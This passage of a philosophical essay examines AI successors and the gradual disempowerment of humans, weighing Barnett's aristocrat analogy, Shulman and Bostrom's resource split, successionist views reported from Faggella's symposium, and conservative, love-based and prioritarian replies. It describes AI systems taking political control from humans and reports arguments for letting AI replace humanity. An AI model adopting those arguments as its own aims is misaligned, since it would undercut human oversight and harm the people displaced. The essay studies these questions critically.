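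A more serious problem is that few humans own much capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that its argument points towards a world where a few owners, executives and officials hold most of the power. It doubts that these people would lose control too, provided that AI systems did what their owners wanted, because there would be only a few dozen of them and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger and strong reasons to co-operate. It guesses that a world in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose their power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

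The same response tries to construct a plausible version of the worry, in which about twenty companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users. Customers prefer systems that play down the long-term dangers, and they come to believe that an AI system's pursuits are as worthwhile as their own. Sensible people invest carefully and keep their share for a while, but there are fewer of them every year.

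If a few dozen humans ended up with power, the human branch as a whole would still have it. This would hardly help Mina and her harbour board, who would have no more influence over a billionaire's AI systems than over AI systems that nobody controlled. The idea that humanity had divided would then do even less to justify her loss of influence, because she would have lost it to other members of her own branch.

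### Barnett's aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks that peaceful disempowerment could be good. In an exchange below the forum version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he compared humans to the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution. Most people don't regret that change, he argued, because economic growth meant that individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off when their class declined, and because most other people, who also mattered, gained. Humans could likewise stay prosperous while AI systems overtook them, and the AI systems might have interests that deserve equal consideration.

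Barnett claimed only that aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off. Some British landowners grew much richer, especially those with coal under their land or a growing city on it, while others lost heavily when grain prices fell late in the nineteenth century. Many Russian nobles lost everything after 1917. This history supports his point that a class can lose relative power without its members suffering, but it also suggests that how they fare depends a good deal on who takes over.

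The comparison works well for wealth but less well for power. In the invented example above, humans are like a duke whose rents keep rising while the factory owners' profits rise faster. But when Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws in 1911, a peer kept his seat, and his sons could stand for the House of Commons. He lost a privilege, which brought him somewhat closer to everyone else. The humans in the comfortable world described at the outset are more like the peasants than the peers, because their elections change almost nothing.

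Aristocrats could also join the class that was replacing them. Their sons went into banking, and their daughters married manufacturers. No human family can join AI systems in a similar way unless people can emulate their brains.

Barnett's analogy also depends on what the power was used for. Aristocrats ruled other people, who had good reason to object. Human control over AI systems might be open to the same objection if AI systems have interests of their own. But people also use their power to run their own towns and schools, and the case against the aristocracy did not deny aristocrats a say in their own affairs. The analogy could therefore justify ending human rule over AI systems without justifying AI rule over humans.

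Turner asked what humans would have left to trade when machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, and compared them, as Hanson does, to retirees who live comfortably on investments and pensions. He said the law would protect them. He pointed out that anyone alive today is helpless against the combined strength of everybody else, yet few people fear it, because they belong to a legal system that protects them. Turner was not persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

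Each of these comparisons leaves something out. Chimpanzees never had property that humans recognised, whereas AI successors might inherit human law and rely on it among themselves. A rule that let them seize human land could then make their own holdings less secure. The people who protect a pensioner's savings mostly expect to be pensioners one day, but no AI system expects to become a human. Humans would be safest if AI systems could not easily remove humans' legal protections without weakening their own.

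Barnett thinks AI systems will probably have morally important interests and that humans should aim to live with them as "moral peers". In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he favours giving them legal rights and a peaceful way into society over pausing AI development. He argues that delaying medical progress by a decade could contribute to about a billion early deaths. A reader replied that even someone who welcomes a largely AI future should want time to study which traits make AI systems co-operative, because those traits will probably determine whether the systems respect human goals once they could easily crush us. Barnett answered that people might use the time badly, and that enforcing a pause would take a lot of surveillance and coercion. The reader's point is still a reason not to rely on the law alone, since laws would protect humans only if much more powerful AI systems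 were disposed to obey them.

Barnett's case, like the impartial argument about the harbour repairs, does not depend on fission. It may show that human losses would be small or outweighed, but it gives no reason to discount them.

### Losing control and losing autonomy

Whether humanity has survived disempowerment depends partly on what people lose along with their political power. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes:

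- **Extinction:** there are no humans left.
- **Near-extinction:** the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years.
- **Loss of autonomy:** AI systems are so dominant that humans can't make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems have political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives.

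They count the first three as humanity failing to survive, but not "mere loss of control". Humanity would therefore survive in Barnett's peaceful future, as long as the law kept protecting people's freedom to choose how to live. If that protection failed and AI systems decided where everyone lived and whom they married, humanity would not have survived, even if nobody had died.

This is a definition, not an argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they use the word "survive" loosely and that readers can substitute their own terms. But the definition does suggest that a human branch needs more than a healthy population to count as a success. If someone woke from My Division in good health but spent the rest of his life following another person's instructions, many people would hesitate to call the operation a success for him.

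The comfortable world is harder to classify. Its people can presumably choose their friends, hobbies and religion, but they can't decide whether their country goes to war, what its schools teach or how much of its land is left for them. If "control their own destiny" is about humans together, it seems to refer to these last choices. If it is about each person's own life, most people in most countries today also have very little control over such things, and nobody says that humanity has already failed to survive.

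Loss of control could also lead to loss of autonomy without anyone choosing it. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that once AI systems outperform people at making decisions, being creative and caring for others, people will gradually lose these skills. Both branches can be good at critical thinking at the same time, but people learn to make decisions by making them. If AI systems have the final say on everything important, humans get less practice, and after a few generations they might be unable to take control back even if the AI systems offered it.

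### Dividing what there is

Disputes over rival goods usually end with each side getting a share. When Czechoslovakia broke up, its two republics divided most of the movable federal property two to one, roughly in proportion to their populations. Dividing resources between humans and AI systems by population would be disastrous for humans, because AI systems could copy themselves until the human share was close to nothing.

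Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider beings they call super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than humans do. A digital mind might need only a little electricity to live well, and might experience many years of life in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

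| | Humans | Super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100% | 0% |
| Policy B | 0% | 100% |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Someone who wants to maximize total well-being will prefer B, but should find C about 99.99 per cent as good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be more than 90 per cent as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so much richer than it is now. Both sides therefore have reason to accept a lower chance of their favourite policy in exchange for a higher chance of C.

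The plan depends on enormous growth. If the economy were a thousand times larger than today's, 0.01 per cent of it would give humans a tenth of what they have now. The economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold for humans to have as much as they do today. But the Sun gives out roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humans currently use, and 0.01 per cent of that would be about two billion times present use.

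Even then, whether C is 90 per cent as good as A for humans depends on how soon extra resources stop adding much to their welfare. Suppose human welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase adds one unit, and today's level counts as zero. The Sun's whole output would be worth about 13.3 units to humans, and 0.01 per cent of it about 9.3, or 70 per cent as much. People who would be satisfied sooner than the logarithm implies would put the figure above 90 per cent. A fair agreement would also need to guarantee humans a minimum until the economy had grown that much.

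Even a generous share of resources would not give humans the final say over anything they held jointly with AI systems. A shareholder with 0.01 per cent of a company can live well on the dividends, but the other shareholders can always outvote her. Since she cannot stop them from changing the rules, she has to trust them to keep paying her.

### Successors with human values

Strong connectedness makes AI successors more likely to share human values, which would seem to make them easier to trust. But successors that shared those values might still give humans low priority.

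Many people think that hospitals and charities should spend their money where it does the most good. Suppose the energy that supports one human for a year could give a thousand AI systems an equally good year each. AI successors that had learned this principle from humans and applied it consistently would conclude that supporting humans was a very inefficient way to do good. They could reach this conclusion without hating humans or misunderstanding what humans value.

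People also care most about their own families and communities. If AI successors inherited this part of human morality, it would not help humans either, because the successors' families and communities would consist mainly of other AI systems. A human and an AI system could share this value and still disagree about who should get the last power station, just as Lefty and Righty have the same desires and both want to elope.

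Other human values would count in favour of the human branch. Many people look after elderly parents who can give them nothing in return, keep promises to the dead and pay to protect rare animals. Most also think it wrong to take a man's house because someone else would enjoy it more. AI successors that thought of humans as their ancestors, or respected property, might support them indefinitely, especially if this took almost none of their resources. How well they treated humans would therefore depend on how much more efficiently they could use the resources, and on how strictly they tried to maximise well-being. The efficiency gap might widen, to humans' disadvantage, as AI systems found ways to live well on less.

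Separate territories would reduce the dependence on goodwill. Humans could keep the final say over Earth, for example, while AI systems governed themselves elsewhere in the solar system and beyond. Neither branch would have to outvote the other, and humans would not be disempowered in their own affairs. But they would still live beside a far stronger neighbour. Luxembourg, which borders France and Germany, has governed itself for most of the past century and a half, but the German army occupied it in both world wars.

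## Whether AI successors make continued human flourishing less valuable

Suppose that people on the human branch gradually stop having children, though nobody forces them to. Over four centuries their numbers fall from billions to a few hundred, and the last woman dies in old age, cared for by kind AI doctors. Nobody has wronged anyone. Many people would still feel that something valuable had ended, but they might disagree about how much value was lost if AI systems went on doing physics and writing songs.

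*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides views about human extinction into three kinds. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if it comes about in a bad way, so a peaceful extinction would be nothing to regret. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what it ends or prevents. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity did not continue. AI successors can make humanity's continuation less valuable only if it has value to begin with, so the question of whether they do arises mainly for people with further-loss views.

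The value of continued human flourishing needs to be explained. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. The main difference survival makes is that other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that is important.

### The redundancy argument

One explanation leads to an argument that the AI branch makes the human branch less valuable:

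1. Humanity's continuation is valuable because it carries on reason, culture and unfinished projects.
2. The AI branch carries these on too.
3. So they would continue even if the human branch withered.
4. So a flourishing human branch adds less value than it would if there were no AI branch.

The conclusion is about how good the future is as a whole, so someone could accept it and still think that every human's pain matters as much as ever.

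Let V(*H*) be the value of a future in which only the human branch flourishes, V(*A*) the value of one in which only the AI branch does, and V(*H*, *A*) the value of one in which both do. A future in which neither flourishes counts as zero. The human branch adds V(*H*, *A*) − V(*A*) to a future in which the AI branch flourishes. If this difference is zero, the human branch is redundant. If it is more than zero but less than V(*H*), the human branch is partly redundant, like a town's second bridge. Having a first child, by contrast, does not make a family's second child partly redundant. The human branch is irreplaceable if it adds at least V(*H*) and the AI branch could not supply the same kind of value.

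### People who would welcome AI successors

Some people think that AI should replace humanity. Erler's commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea to Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994), who suggested that this could be desirable under certain conditions.

In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? An essay in Scientific American uses the same image and says there is no reason to be nostalgic about the human phase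 of evolution.

Some guests wanted to merge with AI, while Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. A researcher from a large AI company said he would not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold such views but that those who do are in very influential positions, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

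One torch can light another and keep burning, so Faggella's image gives people a reason to create conscious AI but no reason to let humanity die out. It would support replacing humans only if humans and AI had to compete for the same resources. The researcher's remark is a weaker argument, because a library also contains human writing, and a world of libraries without readers would console nobody.

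The Vox reporter replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. If so, there is no cosmic point of view from which AI could make humans redundant. But AI systems would presumably be valuable to themselves too, and this reply gives them no reason to keep humans around.

*Why I Am Not a Successionist* takes a more openly partial view. It favors a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets over one run by a supposedly better AI, even if the descendants spread more slowly and their future has less value when judged impartially. This preference is coherent, but it doesn't answer the redundancy argument, which is about how much value the human branch adds rather than whose side to take.

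### Reason and culture without human bodies

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns looks for what is valuable about humanity by imagining futures that lack some part of it. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys people's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In a third, everyone's life is wretched. If these futures seem about as bad as extinction, the value of humanity cannot lie in human bodies alone.

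Finneron-Burns reports that Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and that Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that humans bring about. If humanity's value lies in reason and moral agency wherever they occur, bodies do not matter, and the human branch is close to redundant once AI systems have both capacities. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that if AI systems would have much better lives, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

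Finneron-Burns rejects this by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Following Bernard Williams, she distinguishes between what matters from the universe's point of view and what matters to us. Which species does science may not matter from the universe's point of view, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that it would be no better if machines carried on without humans than if humans simply went extinct.

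Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive. People may feel such kinship, but it is a good reason for choosing one policy over another only if there is a strong enough case that it *should* matter to them.

This objection sets a demanding standard, because a father does not need to prove that his daughter deserves special concern before he gives it. But he doesn't claim that the world is better when she wins a prize than when another child does. Kinship may justify humans in favouring the human branch, and AI systems could favour their own branch for the same reason. But kinship seems a poor basis for saying that a future full of happy, thoughtful AI systems would be no better than an empty one.

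Finneron-Burns also mentions a version of the virus case in which people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. Under this definition, humanity would then be over even if billions of healthy people remained. So, apart from any redundancy, AI successors might lower the value of a disempowered human branch by leaving humans less able to do the things that made it valuable.

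### Whether successors could finish humanity's business

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that extinction would be bad because humanity isn't done yet. He says a project has perpetuation-value if it is good for it to continue, and progress-value if it is good to complete it or bring it closer to completion. Science can have progress-value because it has a goal, the systematic comprehension of nature. Art has no such goal. Picasso is supposed to have said after visiting the Lascaux caves that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

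Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes. Only the last runner crosses the line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. It doesn't matter which people carry the baton. He writes about future humans and does not discuss AI, so his account leaves open whether AI successors could be on the team.

AI successors have some claim to be continuing humanity's scientific work, because they learned the subject from human scientists and would be working on questions that humans asked. How they took over the work may also matter. It is more like a relay if people chose to hand over their unsolved problems than if AI systems simply overtook them. When Robert Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found that Roald Amundsen had got there five weeks earlier. Human beings had reached the Pole, but this was no comfort to Scott's expedition, because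 it had been racing against Amundsen's.

Latecomers in science, unlike those in a race to the Pole, can still get most of what they wanted. If the goal is for someone to understand nature, AI systems could achieve it alone, and the human branch would be redundant for this purpose. But each AI discovery would still leave humans something to learn if the goal is for them to understand nature themselves. A student who follows a proof in a textbook understands the theorem, even though she did not discover it.

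Progress-value also runs out once humanity has finished all its important business, and Knutzen accepts that his account would then no longer explain why extinction would be bad. He imagines people a million years from now who can make no further cultural progress but still enjoy friendship, art and thinking about the quantum world. Their individual lives could still be full of meaning. Very capable AI successors might bring humans to that point within a few decades. Any reason to want the human branch to continue would then have to be something other than unfinished business.

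### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues that people often have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* gives three grounds for this. People value some things because of a personal connection, such as a grandmother's chipped teapot, and others as the particular things they are, such as a medieval church. Cohen also thought people should accept some things as given and not try to reshape them.

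Johann Frick, as Fanciullo summarises him, holds the related view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature. On this view, responding properly to that value includes being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. Frick adds that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not merely that it survives.

These views reject the argument's first step because they value humanity for more than what it carries. For example, a finer church across the square doesn't make the old one less worth keeping. *Alignment and Succession* similarly describes an improved forest where the trees grow handholds, the bears never attack people and there are no ticks. Its author would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace all the others.

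How well this protects the human branch depends on why existing things are worth keeping. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that historical significance would explain many of Cohen's cases. AI successors would share humanity's history up to the split, but that would not make the human branch replaceable, just as opening a museum beside a battlefield is no reason to plough up the battlefield.

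Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to people's attachment to the things that make up their lives and the pain of losing them. On this account, the reason to keep the human branch could weaken without anyone arguing against it. If AI systems produced most films and books, people might become more attached to AI companions than to humanity.

AI systems might also conserve humanity but leave it powerless. Laws protect old buildings partly by stopping their owners from changing the windows. AI systems that valued humanity as Cohen valued old churches might look after it very well but refuse to let people alter it. They might also need only a few million people to conserve humanity. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, and says it is unclear how many trees a forest needs.

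Frick's view has a better answer to the museum problem. A language that survives only in recordings is not flourishing, and languages that people speak keep changing. If the valuable thing is a humanity that makes its own history, AI systems could not preserve it by making that history on humans' behalf.

### Love for humanity

Many people seem to love humanity, in the sense that they care directly about whether it survives and does well. Suppose humans died out and, millions of years later, raccoons evolved into beings as wise and happy as we were. Someone who valued only wisdom and happiness would regret only the millions of years in between, but most people would also be sorry that humans had died out.

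People don't usually transfer their love from one being to another just because the other has the same good qualities or better ones. But love can extend to new beings, and someone who loves humanity now might come to love both branches. Parents who have a second child do not love the first any less, and if the first falls ill while the second thrives, they worry mostly about the first. So if people loved both branches, the AI branch's success would give them no reason to care less about the human branch, and the human branch's decline might lead them to pay it more attention.

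A sceptic can reply that love distorts people's judgement of value. A woman may refuse to leave her husband for a man who would make her happier, and still admit that her life might have gone just as well if she had met the other man first. Her loyalty does not show that the world is better with this marriage in it. Similarly, love for humanity could explain why people want the human branch to flourish without showing that the future would be worse if it didn't. I think this is right about impersonal value, but the woman still has a reason to stay, and people may likewise have a reason to want the human branch to flourish.

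It is also unclear what people love when they love humanity. According to Knutzen, Samuel Scheffler thinks people are attached to a form of life with its own culture and history, not merely to a species. After three hundred years, AI systems might still be playing Bach and arguing about Aristotle while humans had lost interest in both. Someone who loved the culture would then find more of it on the AI branch, but that branch could not replace humans and their descendants for someone who loved the people themselves.

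### Insurance against extinction

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose creating artificial successors as a fallback. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were slowly killing everyone, people could prepare humanoid robots to preserve some of that value.

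Lavazza and Vilaça model their robots on the one in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, which studies a sick girl so that it can stand in for her if she dies. Each robot would learn a particular person's voice, tastes, knowledge and affections, and receive that person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. A machine-learning system would help choose which human traits to pass on, leaving out antisocial ones. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that these robots would probably not be conscious as humans are, but argue that a world of them would still keep part of the human world's value, because the robots could behave morally and might restart biological life from chemicals.

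In reply, Erler calls the proposal an "insurance policy". One might object that the money would be better spent on preventing extinction. Erler grants that it could be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, but doubts that this one would preserve much of value. Few people would want to live longer if they spent the extra years unaware of anything, like a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. A world in which unconscious systems advanced every field, with no one to notice, might not be worth much either. Erler suggests treating the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI.

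One of Knutzen's examples supports this. People form a chain and pass lights along it, making a pattern that would be beautiful from space, but nobody is there to see it and the participants get nothing out of it. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless. He thinks science is different partly because people can take part and find meaning in it. If AI successors were not conscious, the science they completed might be much more like the chain of lights.

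So the second step of the redundancy argument depends on what the AIs in the AI branch are like. *Should The Future Be Human?* treats AI successors as more acceptable if they are conscious, are clearly separate individuals, and have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A branch without consciousness would hardly be flourishing, and it would replace little of the human branch's value.

AI successors can make human survival less important by reducing how much value extinction would destroy, but this effect is limited. Suppose a future in which humans flourish is worth 100, a future with nobody is worth 0, and stored successors that wake only after human extinction would preserve 40 of that value. Without the successors, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1. With them, it is worth 0.6, because extinction would destroy 60 instead of 100, though a future in which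 humans flourish is still worth 100.

Suppose that humans survive, but disempowerment reduces the value of their future from 100 to 30. The stored successors do not reduce this loss of 70, because they stay switched off as long as there are humans. They are like a life insurance policy, which pays nothing to a pianist who loses the use of her hands.

In the comfortable world described at the outset, the AI branch already runs the economy, so it is not like an insurance policy held in reserve. If building it caused humans to lose power, it was a poor way to insure them. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* supports building a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. That is consistent with refusing one now, just as someone can sign an organ donor card without wanting surgeons to operate while she is healthy.

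### Replacing humans with happier beings

Welfarists think that only well-being makes a future better or worse. If they simply add up everyone's well-being, human welfare still counts fully, so the human branch is not redundant. But a happy human may be replaceable. If the resources that support her could instead support ten AI systems, each with a hundred times her well-being, replacing her would produce a thousand times as much well-being.

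The exchange also raises average well-being. Even prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would count it as an improvement, because ten very happy lives still add more value than one happy life. If every exchange makes the world better, then in a world of a hundred humans, the best outcome comes from repeating it a hundred times, which leaves no humans.

A view called group prioritarianism tries to stop this without appealing to anything except well-being. It gives priority to worse-off groups, so that a unit of well-being counts for less the more its group already has. If *W*ₕ is the total well-being of humans and *W*ₐ that of AI systems, one version is:

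value = √*W*ₕ + √*W*ₐ

Suppose AI systems turn resources into well-being a thousand times as efficiently as humans. If humans get *x* per cent of all resources and AI systems get *y* per cent, value is proportional to √*x* + √(1000*y*). This is highest when *y* is a thousand times *x*, so humans should get about 0.1 per cent. If AI systems are ten thousand times as efficient, humans should get about 0.01 per cent, the share they have in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With logarithms in place of square roots, each group gets half, however efficient the AI systems are. On this view, the best world therefore includes some humans, but how many depends heavily on which curve one chooses.

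It also depends on treating humans and AI systems as two groups. If they are two branches of one humanity, someone might treat them as one group, whose value would be √(*W*ₕ + *W*ₐ). The best share for humans would then be zero. With human well-being at 100 and AI well-being at 100,000, the human branch adds 10 to the value of the future as a separate group, but only about 0.16 as part of a joint one. Humans would therefore lose the protection that this view gives them if AI successors were counted as part of humanity, an idea that was supposed to console them.

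A group prioritarian can reply that shared ancestry does not settle which groups count. One plausible rule is that groups count when the differences between them explain large gaps in well-being, as the difference between humans and very efficient AI systems does. The rule would need much more detail to exclude arbitrary groups, such as everyone who is exactly as happy as Bob.

The view has some unattractive results. A vast population whose lives are barely worth living can have more total well-being than a few very happy aristocrats. When it does, the view can favour creating one more aristocrat with a mediocre life over doubling the well-being of everyone else. Humans could end up as the aristocrats if AI systems were numerous and only slightly happy.

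### Which accounts leave the human branch something to add

The accounts differ on how much value the human branch adds when AI successors flourish, and on what humans would have to keep to add that value.

| Source of value | The human branch is | What humans have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and moral agency of any kind (Bostrom, Ord) | Redundant, or nearly so | Nothing |
| Finishing projects such as science (Knutzen) | Redundant if AI successors are on the team, partly redundant if humans also need to understand the results | A part in the work |
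| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Irreplaceable, at least to humans | Their own thinking and culture |
| Existing things of value (Cohen, Frick) | Irreplaceable | Their character and, for Frick, their flourishing |
| Humanity as an object of love | Irreplaceable to those who love it | Whatever people love about it |
| Total well-being | Not redundant, but replaceable | Happy lives, if nothing else would use the resources better |
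| Well-being of groups | Irreplaceable if humans are a separate group | A share of the resources |

Several of these accounts require humans to think, make things and argue for themselves, which they could hardly do if AI systems made every important decision. None directly requires humans to control the world economy or command its armies. On the accounts that require humans to think and argue for themselves, there is a reason to give Mina's harbour board its powers back besides Mina's own claim to a say. When the people of a town argue about what to build on their quay, they carry on some of the reasoning and culture that make a human future valuable, and AI systems could not do that for them, even though they might choose a better building.
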